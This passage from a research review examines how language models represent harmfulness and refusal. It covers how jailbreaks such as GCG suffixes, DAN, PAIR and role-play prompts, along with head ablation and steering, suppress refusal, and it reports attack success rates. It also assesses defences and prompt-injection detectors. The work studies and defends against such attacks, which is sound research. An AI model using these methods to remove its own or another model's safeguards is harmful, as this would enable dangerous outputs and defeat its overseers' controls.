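*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws the clearest distinction between harmfulness and refusal. It examines two kinds of prompts that chat models handled wrongly: harmful requests they accepted and harmless requests they refused. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests.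 Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern.

This gave Zhao and colleagues a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

One experiment tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects by following a request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

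The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the direction made the model agree instead of refusing, but the result for the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is itself a word of refusal. With a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which would be odd if the vector had no effect on the model's judgement or on anything else. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues explain that the direction mostly triggers words that mean refusal.

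For some types of jailbreak, the harmfulness signal remained strong. With an adversarial suffix, a strong signal at the request's own tokens would be little evidence that the model still treats the whole message as harmful, because the suffix can't change the activations there. Testing this requires measuring the signal at the end of the suffix or later.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* found that successful jailbreaks lowered a harmfulness signal in most of its four models, which seems to contradict this work. Much of that drop could be a drop in refusal, because the paper took its harmfulness vector from a template token that marks the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found a refusal signal. Adding the vector to harmless questions also caused refusals. A vector averaged over the whole instruction gave similar results, though the drop was smaller in most models.

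In either case, the size of the drop did not determine success. In Qwen1.5-14B, a role-play prompt lowered the signal relatively little but succeeded on 96.9% of requests. The prompts that lowered it most, which mixed the harmful request with harmless writing tasks, were not the most successful.

### Harm and refusal as separate features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reached a similar separation by another method in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers used seven categories of harmful request to look for features that affected refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

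The researchers treated features that mattered in all seven categories as refusal features, and features specific to certain categories as harm features. The names are partly a result of this sorting, but suppressing the harm features also reduced the activity of the refusal features, by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. Harm features therefore seem to drive refusal features, at least in part.

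Yeo and colleagues then compared disguised harmful requests with openly harmful versions of the same requests, which the models refused:

| Model | Result of the disguised request | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Model complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Model refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model refused | 10% | 5% |

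In both models, successful jailbreaks reduced refusal features more than harm features. The Llama result fits better with a model that detects harm but complies anyway, since in Gemma the harm features also fell by half.

GCG did not work well on these models, so the researchers tested suffixes of readable text, with words that framed the request as fiction or satire. These reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single such word caused most of the drop, and suppressing the harm features after that made little further difference. The word's meaning could make a request seem less harmful, so the result may not apply to meaningless suffixes.

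The pattern varies across attacks. *HARC* (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals separately for three types of jailbreak. A role-play prompt called DAN lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another, made the request look harmless but raised the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming problem, lowered both signals. For DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again once the model was writing its reply, too late to affect the outcome.

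None of the three is an adversarial suffix, so they can't show which pattern suffixes follow. But PAIR shows that a jailbreak can succeed without lowering the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, which is hard to explain if every jailbreak works by removing it. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found that context can change what a word means to the model in layers after the one where researchers measure refusal.

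### What GCG suffixes share with other jailbreaks

Despite these differences, the jailbreak vectors in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that come from one type of jailbreak also work on other types. Each vector is the average change that one type makes to the activations. For GCG, each request had its own suffix, so the average kept only the changes that the suffixes had in common.

Subtracting the GCG vector stopped every one of 240 to 260 previously successful jailbreaks of various types, in each of the three models where the researchers tried it. Random vectors of the same length left 57 to 66% of the jailbreaks working. The researchers also added the GCG vector to harmful requests that had no jailbreak:

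| Model | Harmful answers with the GCG vector | Harmful answers with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 78.6% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 92.9% | 0.0% |

A vector can thus carry the effect of a GCG suffix over to other requests without the string, as the task view predicts. But a vector that only opposes refusal would do the same. That would also explain why the vector works against role-play prompts and requests for poems, which share no obvious task with a meaningless string. If the vector only opposes refusal, any task would be in the part that differs between jailbreak types.

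*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that jailbreaks add something as well as weakening refusal. In five models and with seven attack methods, jailbreaks strengthened components that favour words of agreement and weakened those that favour words of refusal. However, the researchers got both sets of words from a single direction, which separates safe from harmful prompts, with agreement at one end and refusal at the other. Moving along that direction would strengthen agreement and weaken refusal at the same time, even if the jailbreak added no task.

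### The insertion test

A more decisive experiment would take the part of a suffix's effect unrelated to refusal and insert it into harmless prompts. If the suffix adds a task, the model should start doing that task.

Researchers would record the activations at the template tokens for $N$ harmful requests, with and without one universal suffix. They would average the differences and project out the refusal direction:

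$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i' - a_i), \qquad \bar{d}_{\perp} = \bar{d} - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}\bar{d}.$$

Averaging cancels changes that vary from request to request. In the two-axis example, suffix B leaves (0, 3) and suffix A leaves nothing. The researchers would then add $\bar{d}_{\perp}$ to harmless prompts without the suffix, at the same layers and positions, and compare the replies with normal ones. The test depends on what the model does, so it would work even if the vector can't be translated into words.

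If the suffix adds a format, such as numbered steps, it would be easy to detect, because requests for a recipe, a poem and a film summary should all come back in that format. The task "answer the user's question" is harder to detect, because the model already answers harmless questions without the suffix. The test would need prompts that contain a question but ask for something else, such as "Translate into French: What is the capital of Japan?" If the suffix adds this task, the model should tend to reply "Tokyo" instead of translating.

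The thesis on imitating steering vectors ran a simpler version with its German suffixes. It averaged the changes that the 30 suffixes made in Gemma-2-2B, then added the average as the model processed the same prompts without a suffix. The model replied in German to 66.7% of them, or 80.0% with the vector doubled. Vectors from single suffixes did worse, at 50.0% and 63.3%, which suggests that averaging removes irrelevant changes. The thesis did not try this with its anti-refusal suffixes. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* added a GCG vector, but only on harmful requests and without removing the vector's refusal component.

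The German suffixes would also be a good check on the insertion test. If the test failed to recover German from them, its failure to find a task in a jailbreak suffix would be only weak evidence that the suffix doesn't add one.

An insertion test needs other controls too, because almost any large intervention changes a model's behaviour. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, replacing the whole residual stream during a prefilling attack seemed to restore refusal completely, but it did so even when the new activations came from harmless prompts. Even when the intervention restored only a few directions related to harm, random directions produced a third to a half of the effect. An insertion test should therefore include random vectors of the same length, as well as vectors from suffixes that failed to jailbreak the model.

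Removing one refusal direction may also not be enough, since some models have a cone of refusal directions. Researchers should remove all of these, and probably the harmfulness direction too, or they could mistake what is left of the refusal signal for a task. But this would also remove any part of the task that overlaps with those directions. Averaging would similarly lose task information if the suffix sets a different task for each request. A negative result would therefore count against a general task that is separate from refusal, but not against a task that overlaps with the removed directions or varies by request.

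If a consistent task did appear, it could still play no part in the jailbreak. Researchers could check by inserting the refusal component and the remainder into harmful requests, separately and together. If the refusal component alone produced as many harmful answers as the two together, the task would be unnecessary. If the refusal component alone mostly produced evasive or irrelevant replies, and adding the remainder turned them into real answers, the jailbreak would depend on both.

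## Do the same attention heads carry tasks and refusal?

If an adversarial suffix works by setting a task, it should act through the attention heads that carry tasks in ordinary prompts. The best candidates are function-vector heads, particularly those that respond to instructions. Researchers have published lists of these heads and lists of heads that support refusal, but comparing the lists is not enough, because each study picks heads by its own test, and different tests can pick different heads even in the same model.

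### How studies choose their heads

Function-vector scores depend on the right answer to a task, whereas studies of refusal use several other tests.

Some look at what a head writes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Attention Heads*, project each head's output $O_h$ at the last token of a harmful prompt onto the refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

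Because of the absolute value, a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes equally strongly for it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) instead applies a trained refusal probe to each head's output, which keeps the sign. In reasoning models, this identified a small group of heads that suppress refusal.

*SafeSeek* (2026) describes the Ships score, which is the average drop in the probability of refusal when one head is removed. A related search builds up a set of heads step by step. *First Token Matters* (2026) estimates each head's importance by summing the attribution scores of its outgoing connections.

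Researchers also identify heads by where they attend. Srivastava and Panda used attention to the system prompt. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Qwen3-4B that attend to the empty space left when the model's written reasoning is switched off. Removing these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did.

| Study | Test | Model | Heads chosen | Main location |
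|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Effect on the right answer to a task | GPT-J | 10 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Size of output along the refusal direction | Llama 2 7B | Top 50 for each prompt | Middle to upper layers |
| Yin and colleagues | Contribution to refusal that falls under attack | Llama 2 7B | 20 | Layers 0–3 |
| *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* | Attack success rises when the head is zeroed | Llama 2 7B | Up to 3 | – |
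| Srivastava and Panda | Attention to the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | 20 | Nine in layer 0 |
| *First Token Matters* | Attribution scores for refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | – |

The two lists based on the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B can differ this much without either being wrong, because they were made with different methods. Huang and colleagues found that two heads in layer 12 and two in layer 16 ranked near the top for all 50 of their harmful prompts. Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction back from layer 14, so their list could not have included a head in layer 16. Their method also counts the effects early heads have through later heads, whereas Huang and colleagues count only what a head writes directly.

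A deeper problem is that a small overlap between two lists does not show that they belong to different mechanisms. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made models refuse requests involving hate and crime by zeroing selected rows of their weight matrices, rather than heads. Two ways of selecting the rows both worked, although their lists shared few rows. Zeroing random rows from the same layers did not work. A list may therefore be only one of several that would work.

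A repeatable ranking can still be wrong about which parts of a model matter. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows in Llama-3.1-8B by average activation, and the ranking barely changed when they used 8 text samples instead of 128. But when they removed the 30% of rows ranked least important, the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

### Selecting many heads at once

In *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring attention heads one at a time misses heads that matter only in combination. Their method gives every head a probability of being selected. It repeatedly draws a set of heads, replaces their outputs at the last token while the model processes a harmful request, and compares the model's reply with a harmful reference reply. If the replacement brings the reply closer to the reference,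 the method raises the probabilities of the heads in that set. The researchers call the selected heads' replacement values safety vectors.

They ran the search on Llama 2 7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, replacing each head's output either with zero or with its average over harmful instructions. Replacing about 1% of heads raised attack success to 50% or more in most of the models, though Qwen2.5 changed more gradually. Success levelled off at about 30% of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, 1% is about 10 heads and 30% is about 307.

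In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, with 160 heads set to zero, the model declined a request and then partly answered it. With 320 it complied, and with 640 its text was incoherent.

The jointly selected heads had a far larger effect than heads selected by Ships. These are the success rates on AdvBench, using whichever replacement rule worked better for each model:

| Model | No intervention | Heads selected by Ships | Heads selected jointly |
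|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% | 33.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 15.2% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 0.4% | 100.0% |

On Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the Ships intervention also damaged the models' normal functioning, which probably explains why the success rate fell below its starting level. As a check, Chu and colleagues inserted random values or averages from harmless instructions. Neither had much effect, which shows that the inserted values matter. To test whether the choice of heads also matters, they would need to apply the successful replacements to random heads.

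The two replacement rules selected largely different heads, which Chu and colleagues interpret as two separate safety pathways. The results of Eswar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that refusal is redundant and each search found a different set of heads that was enough to break it. Two random sets of 307 heads out of 1,024 would share about 92 heads, or 30% of each set, so 30% is the baseline for judging whether an overlap between sets of that size is low.

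Chu and colleagues took the idea for their method from function vectors but did not measure function-vector scores. Since their search rewards replies that resemble a harmful answer, it could select heads that carry the task of answering as well as heads that support refusal. Scoring the same heads on ordinary tasks would help distinguish the two kinds.

### The search for a compact refusal circuit

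Refusal might not depend on a small set of heads. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by removing each of its 336 attention heads, one at a time, and no removal reduced refusal. Removing the attention from a whole layer in the middle of the model didn't reduce refusal either. Removing attention from the first layer, or from every layer, stopped the refusals, but only because the model then wrote gibberish.

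A check on Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters and heavier safety training, also found no single component that selectively removed refusal. The study did not test individual MLP neurons or sparse features, so a compact mechanism could still exist there.

This does not conflict with the result of Chu and colleagues, who replaced about ten heads across several layers at once, while the sweep removed heads one at a time. If other heads can sustain refusal when one is removed, the sweep would miss a group that matters only when all its heads are removed together.

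The same study asked whether the model still registers harm when it complies. It supplied an affirmative opening to the reply and measured harm with a linear probe at the last token of the prompt. Each model received 100 harmful prompts:

| Model | Refusal, no opening | Refusal, with opening | Average harm score when the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
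| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

Harmless prompts scored 0.055 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The high scores are partly guaranteed, because the opening comes after the prompt and cannot change the prompt's activations. The experiment does show that these models complied with requests they had represented as clearly harmful. The result does not apply to adversarial suffixes, because a suffix is part of the prompt and can change the activation at its last token.

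With a weaker opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and complied with 29, so the two groups could be compared to look for the decision itself. A full linear probe separated them with an AUC of about 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while the best single direction reached only 0.73. These figures are uncertain with so few prompts, but they suggest that the decision is spread over several directions. If it is also spread over many heads, any short list of "refusal heads" will leave out much of the mechanism.

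### What ablation can miss

Srivastava and Panda found that removing certain attention heads leaves refusal intact, but redirecting the same heads' attention can undermine it. To see how both can be true, suppose three heads each add 2 units to the refusal signal, and the model refuses when the total is above 3.

| Change to one head | Total signal | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Refusal |
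| Removed | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | Refusal |
| Redirected, so that it writes −2 | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | Answer |

The three heads together produce the whole signal, but removing any one of them has no visible effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters.

Something similar happens with induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compared removing one head from a layer with keeping only that head in the layer. In one case, the two had very similar effects on performance because the other heads together could make up for the missing one. The paper warns that researchers who rely on removal alone can dismiss components that do contribute.

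If ablating a head has no effect, that shows only that the rest of the model can produce the same behavior without it. A suffix could still affect that head, because suffixes change heads' outputs rather than removing the heads. If ablating function-vector heads does stop a jailbreak, the suffix may depend on those heads to set a task, or the model may depend on them to write any useful answer.

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because the head stays active. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used patching on readable prompts that surround a harmful request with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions on the task, rules and output format. In Llama-3.1-8B, they patched selected heads and MLPs between runs of the same request with and without one of these parts. Their controls were random groups with the same number of heads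 in each layer as the selected group.

Replacing the selected outputs had clear effects in the tests of the closing instructions. This is the closest existing evidence that text that sets a task can affect refusal through identifiable components. But these instructions were in plain language, and heads that respond to them might not respond to a meaningless string.

### A study that would measure the overlap

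No published study appears to have measured how much function-vector heads and refusal heads overlap. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for such a study because Davidson and colleagues have already extracted function vectors from it using both examples and instructions. In tests by Chu and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 48.1% of AdvBench requests, so there would also be enough successes and failures to compare.

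Every head would need several scores from the same model:

- **Task:** function-vector scores from examples and from instructions, and an induction score.
- **Refusal:** its contribution to the refusal direction, with the sign kept, and the drop in refusal when it is removed.
- **Suffix:** how much compliance rises when its output from a successful suffix attack replaces its output from the plain request.

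Refusal is a learned response to a prompt, and it may depend on some of the same attention heads as other tasks. The suffix score matters most because refusal heads and task heads could overlap even if no suffix works through the heads they share.

The overlap then needs a chance baseline, with random heads drawn from the same layers as the task and refusal heads. The top 2% of 1,024 heads is 20 heads. Two random sets of 20 from the whole model share 0.4 heads on average, and three or more only about 0.6% of the time. If both kinds of head occur only in the same five layers, which contain 160 heads, random sets from those layers would share 2.5 heads on average. Three shared heads would then be unremarkable, but a baseline drawn from the whole model would make them look like strong evidence.

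Cut-offs for the top heads can also mislead. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), the overlap between the top ten heads of two versions of a model was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell to 0.03 when the researchers broke ties at random. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares full rankings as well as top sets, and notes that agreement between two tests isn't independent if one was applied only to heads the other had selected. Full rankings would also show whether the scores are related even where the top sets barely overlap, as Yin and Steinhardt found they were for function-vector and induction heads.

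The last step would be to remove each set of heads during suffix attacks, replacing their outputs with averages from harmless prompts. The views predict different results:

| View of the suffix | Heads with high suffix scores | Removing function-vector heads | Removing refusal heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a task | Function-vector heads, mainly those for instructions | Refusal returns | Attack still works |
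| Only distracts from the request | Refusal heads | Same as random heads | Attack still works |
| Draws attention and adds content against refusal | Refusal heads | Same as random heads | Some refusal returns |
| Strengthens the habit of continuing text | Continuation heads | Same as random heads | Attack still works |

Removing refusal heads distinguishes two versions of the attention view. If the suffix only distracts a head, the head adds little to the refusal signal, so removing it doesn't weaken the attack. If the suffix makes the head write against refusal, as the token scores of Yin and colleagues suggest, removing the head also removes something that helps the attack.

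Researchers would have to count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately, and run the same ablations on harmless requests. Otherwise a model that could no longer answer anything would look like one that had regained its ability to refuse. They should also repeat the ablations leaving out the heads that belong to both sets, and ablate groups of different sizes in case other heads take over for the missing ones. If ablating function-vector heads still had no effect, copying in their outputs from a run on the request without the suffix would be a fairer test of the task view than ablation alone.

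## Can steering make refusal more robust?

If an adversarial suffix has to act through particular connections or attention heads, a developer could weaken those while the model runs, without retraining it. Researchers have built several defences on this idea. Each assumes one of the explanations of how suffixes work, so its results are also evidence about that explanation, but only indirectly, because a defence can stop an attack for a different reason than its designers expected.

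### Weakening the strongest contributions from the user's message

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominate the chat template tokens, and they turned this finding into a defence called hijacking suppression. It has three steps:

1. List every vector that an attention head copies from the user's message to the chat template tokens, in all layers.
2. Rank these vectors by attention weight and select the top 1%.
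3. Multiply each selected vector by 0.1 while the model generates its reply.

The defence doesn't require knowing where the suffix begins, or whether there is one. But ordinary prompts also have a top 1%, so the defence changes the model's computation on every prompt.

The researchers tested it on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes for each of three models. They chose the prompts so that 60% were successful jailbreaks, 20% were failures and 20% were borderline cases, so the 60% starting rate doesn't measure how often GCG works. To check whether the method made the models worse at other tasks, they used AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to harmless instructions over a reference model's, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

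| Model | Attack success, before and after | AlpacaEval, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0%, 9.3% | 65.6%, 63.4% | 56.7%, 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0%, 16.3% | 35.2%, 34.2% | 57.5%, 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0%, 23.7% | 54.3%, 52.7% | 67.3%, 66.7% |

No score on the harmless tests fell by more than 2.2 points, but individual replies changed more than these averages reflect. Their word overlap with the original replies, measured by ROUGE-L, was 0.55 to 0.70, where 1 means identical wording.

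Unlike attention knockout, this defence helps separate distraction from the effect of the content a suffix adds. It shrinks the copied vectors after the head has distributed its attention, so it reduces $b$ in the identity $u = w\,u' + b$ and leaves $w$ unchanged.

In the made-up head from earlier, the request adds 0.6 units to the refusal signal and the suffix subtracts 0.6. Suppressing the suffix's vector reduces its contribution to −0.06, which leaves 0.54 units. Knockout, which also returns the attention the suffix took from the request, would give 1.5. Suppression stopped most of the jailbreaks, which suggests that the suffix's content matters. If suffixes only drew attention away from the request, shrinking what the model copies from them should do little.

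This inference may not hold. Some of the selected vectors may come from the request rather than the suffix. A change in an early layer can also alter how later layers distribute attention, and normalisation rescales what remains, so the request may regain some influence.

### Steering with safety heads and continuation heads

Head competition steering, from *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, rests on the view that refusal competes with the habit of continuing text. For every new token, the model runs three times on the same text. One run is unchanged, one multiplies the outputs of the safety heads by three, and one does the same to the continuation heads. Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the defence combines the scores:

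$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}}).$$

The difference in brackets shows which tokens the safety heads favour more than the continuation heads do, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. Suppose, with made-up numbers and $\alpha = 1$, that two tokens could come next:

| Next token | Unchanged | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
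| "I" (opens a refusal) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 + (4 − 1) = 5 |
| "First" (opens an answer) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 + (3 − 5) = 2 |

The unchanged model would begin an answer, while the steered model would refuse.

The method needs three runs per token, so the researchers also trained a distilled version that needs only one. They collected the steered model's replies to AdvBench requests and fine-tuned a small set of added weights to reproduce its token probabilities. They compared both versions with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with steering that used random heads. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

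| Model | Version | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 26% | 58% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| | Safety fine-tuning | 8% | 10% | 44.2% | 26.3% |
| | Random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| | Head competition steering | 11% | 10% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| | Distilled | 9% | 12% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 36% | 68% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
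| | Safety fine-tuning | 18% | 11% | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| | Random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| | Head competition steering | 9% | 7% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| | Distilled | 8% | 5% | 74.1% | 71.9% |

Amplifying random heads barely reduced attack success, so the choice of heads matters. The main drawback of steering is worse instruction following, where Qwen2.5 lost 10.9 points. It lost 7.4 points with random heads, so most of the loss seems to come from amplifying any heads rather than from opposing the continuation heads in particular.

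The distilled model avoids nearly all of these side effects. The paper suggests that training gives smoother behaviour than intervening at every token. A simpler explanation is that the distilled model was trained only on replies to harmful requests, so it learned to refuse them without learning how steering disrupts replies to other requests. In that case, distillation is a form of safety fine-tuning with better examples, and its success provides little evidence about competition between heads.

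The attack success figures probably make the defence look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers picked $\alpha$ for each model by comparing results on the same two sets of requests that appear in the table. At $\alpha = 1$ instead of 3, attack success on Llama 2 was 20% and 28%. The attack also used the readable phrase placed at the start of the reply, so the results do not show whether the defence would stop an adversarial suffix.

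### Giving privileged instructions more weight

An operator might instead strengthen the instructions that are supposed to take priority. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with V-Steer, a method that treats a conflict between the system prompt and the user's message as a competition between two tasks and changes how much each contributes.

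V-Steer begins with a single run over the prompt, which gives the model's most likely first token. The method then measures how much the privileged text and the conflicting text each add to that token's logit through every attention head. It selects the heads where the conflicting text contributes more. In those heads, it edits the value vectors, which are what a head reads from each token before weighting them by attention:

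$$v_t' = \begin{cases} 3.5\,v_t & \text{if token } t \text{ is in the privileged text,} \\ 0.25\,v_t & \text{if token } t \text{ is in the conflicting text.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the system's instruction and 60% to the user's. After the edit, the head behaves as though the weights were 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.70 and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The model stores the edited vectors and reuses them for the whole reply, so it makes the change only once. On Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer slowed generation by about 1%, whereas editing the attention weights directly made it 2.4 times slower.

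Three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, tested on Geng and colleagues' conflicting constraints, followed the system's instruction in 4 to 18% of cases without steering and in 70 to 92% with V-Steer. When a sentence was instead added to the system prompt stressing that the model must always obey the constraint, the rate was at most 32%. V-Steer could also make models follow an instruction attributed to an intern over one from a chief executive, so it does more than strengthen whichever instruction the model already prefers. By contrast, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering vector worked in only one direction on some conflicts.

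The results are less impressive on safety. Zeng and colleagues also used IHEval, a benchmark with more realistic conflicts. Its safety tests include attempts to hijack the model or extract hidden instructions.

| Method | Rules, Llama-3.1-8B | Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | Rules, Qwen2.5-7B | Safety, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.8% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| V-Steer | 70.8% | 39.1% | 54.8% | 30.4% |
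| V-Steer with a prompt stating the hierarchy | 67.8% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| Best trained model in the comparison | 64.9% | 85.5% | 53.5% | 61.2% |

V-Steer beat the trained models at following rules but not on safety. A simpler way of marking the privileged and conflicting text, combined with the prompt, raised Llama's safety score to 75.4%, still below the best trained model's score.

Steering can also do harm when the system and user instructions agree. In that case, V-Steer lowered Llama's average score by only 2.0 points, but its scores on the two kinds of safety test fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points. In a separate test, suppressing the entire user message, which contained the question, lowered Llama's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. Milder suppression lowered the MMLU score by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience to the system prompt in conflicts from 6.8% to 60.6%.

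That test points to the main difficulty in using V-Steer against an adversarial suffix. The request and the suffix are both in the user's message, and the operator doesn't know where one ends and the other begins. Suppressing the whole message weakens the request along with the suffix. There may also be no suitable text to strengthen, because refusal usually comes from training. A system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests would supply a privileged text, and might help in some models, as the default system prompt did in Llama 2 7B.

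### Detecting a shift of attention

A defence can also flag a suspicious prompt without changing the model's activations. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) did this for prompt injection in *Attention Tracker*. They found that certain attention heads normally attend to the user's or operator's instruction but shift to the injected one during an attack. They call this the distraction effect, and it parallels the attention view of jailbreak suffixes.

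To find these heads, they used 30 harmless sentences and the same sentences with a simple injected instruction. They kept a head only if its attention to the original instruction differed clearly between the two sets:

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A head that gives the instruction 60% of its attention normally and 20% under attack, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, passes because 60 − 12 = 48 is more than 20 + 16 = 36. The detector averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction, and flags the prompt if this focus score is too low. The model computes its attention weights anyway, so detection costs almost nothing extra.

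Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Attention Tracker beat existing detectors by up to 10 percentage points. Hung and colleagues also reported that the same attention heads worked across datasets.

That last finding did not hold for AI agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the output of tools such as banking software. Detection was close to chance for most of the same five models, although the test used only 51 samples.

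The likely cause is the length of the tool outputs. Attention Tracker's code computes the focus score as the instruction's share of the combined attention to the instruction and the data. If the sum of $e^s$ is 6 for the instruction and 4 for a short, harmless email, the instruction's share is 60%. If a long, harmless bank record has a sum of 54 instead, the share is only 10%, and a detector calibrated on short texts would flag the record.

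Kawasaki and Lee replaced the simple average with a weighted sum over all heads. Leaving out a small correction, the weight of head $h$ is

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_h^{\text{attack}} - \mu_h^{\text{normal}}}{(\sigma_h^{\text{attack}})^2 + (\sigma_h^{\text{normal}})^2}.$$

A head gets more weight if its focus score changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise. Heads that attend more to the instruction during an attack, which the original method ignores, are now included too. These changes improved detection in agent settings, but a classifier trained on other data still did poorly on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore need examples from the setting where the detector will run.

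A more favourable result comes from newer models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared Attention Tracker with four other methods on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The study used 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts per model, all in one fixed format, and separated the injections that the model followed from those it did not. One of the other methods, PIShield, is a linear probe trained to detect injections in a prompt.

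| Detector | Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was better at detecting successful attacks, and PIShield was better at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the two methods measure different things. A probe for injections responds when the model recognises one, and a model that recognises an injection may be more likely to resist it. A shift of attention shows that the injected text is influencing the reply. This result agrees with the attention view and extends it to larger models than most suffix research has used. But the successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording or length, and Gupta and Tembey did not intervene on attention to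 test its effect.

These instructions are readable and sit in a separate data field, so the results may not carry over to jailbreak suffixes. The detector works only if the instruction's tokens are identified. With a jailbreak, it would have to separate the request from the suffix inside one message, which is the same problem V-Steer has.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks usually makes it look stronger than it is, because real attackers can adapt. In published work, neither hijacking suppression nor head competition steering has been tested by its designers against an attacker who knew about it. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their injections based on whether the model obeyed, but they didn't use the detectors' scores.

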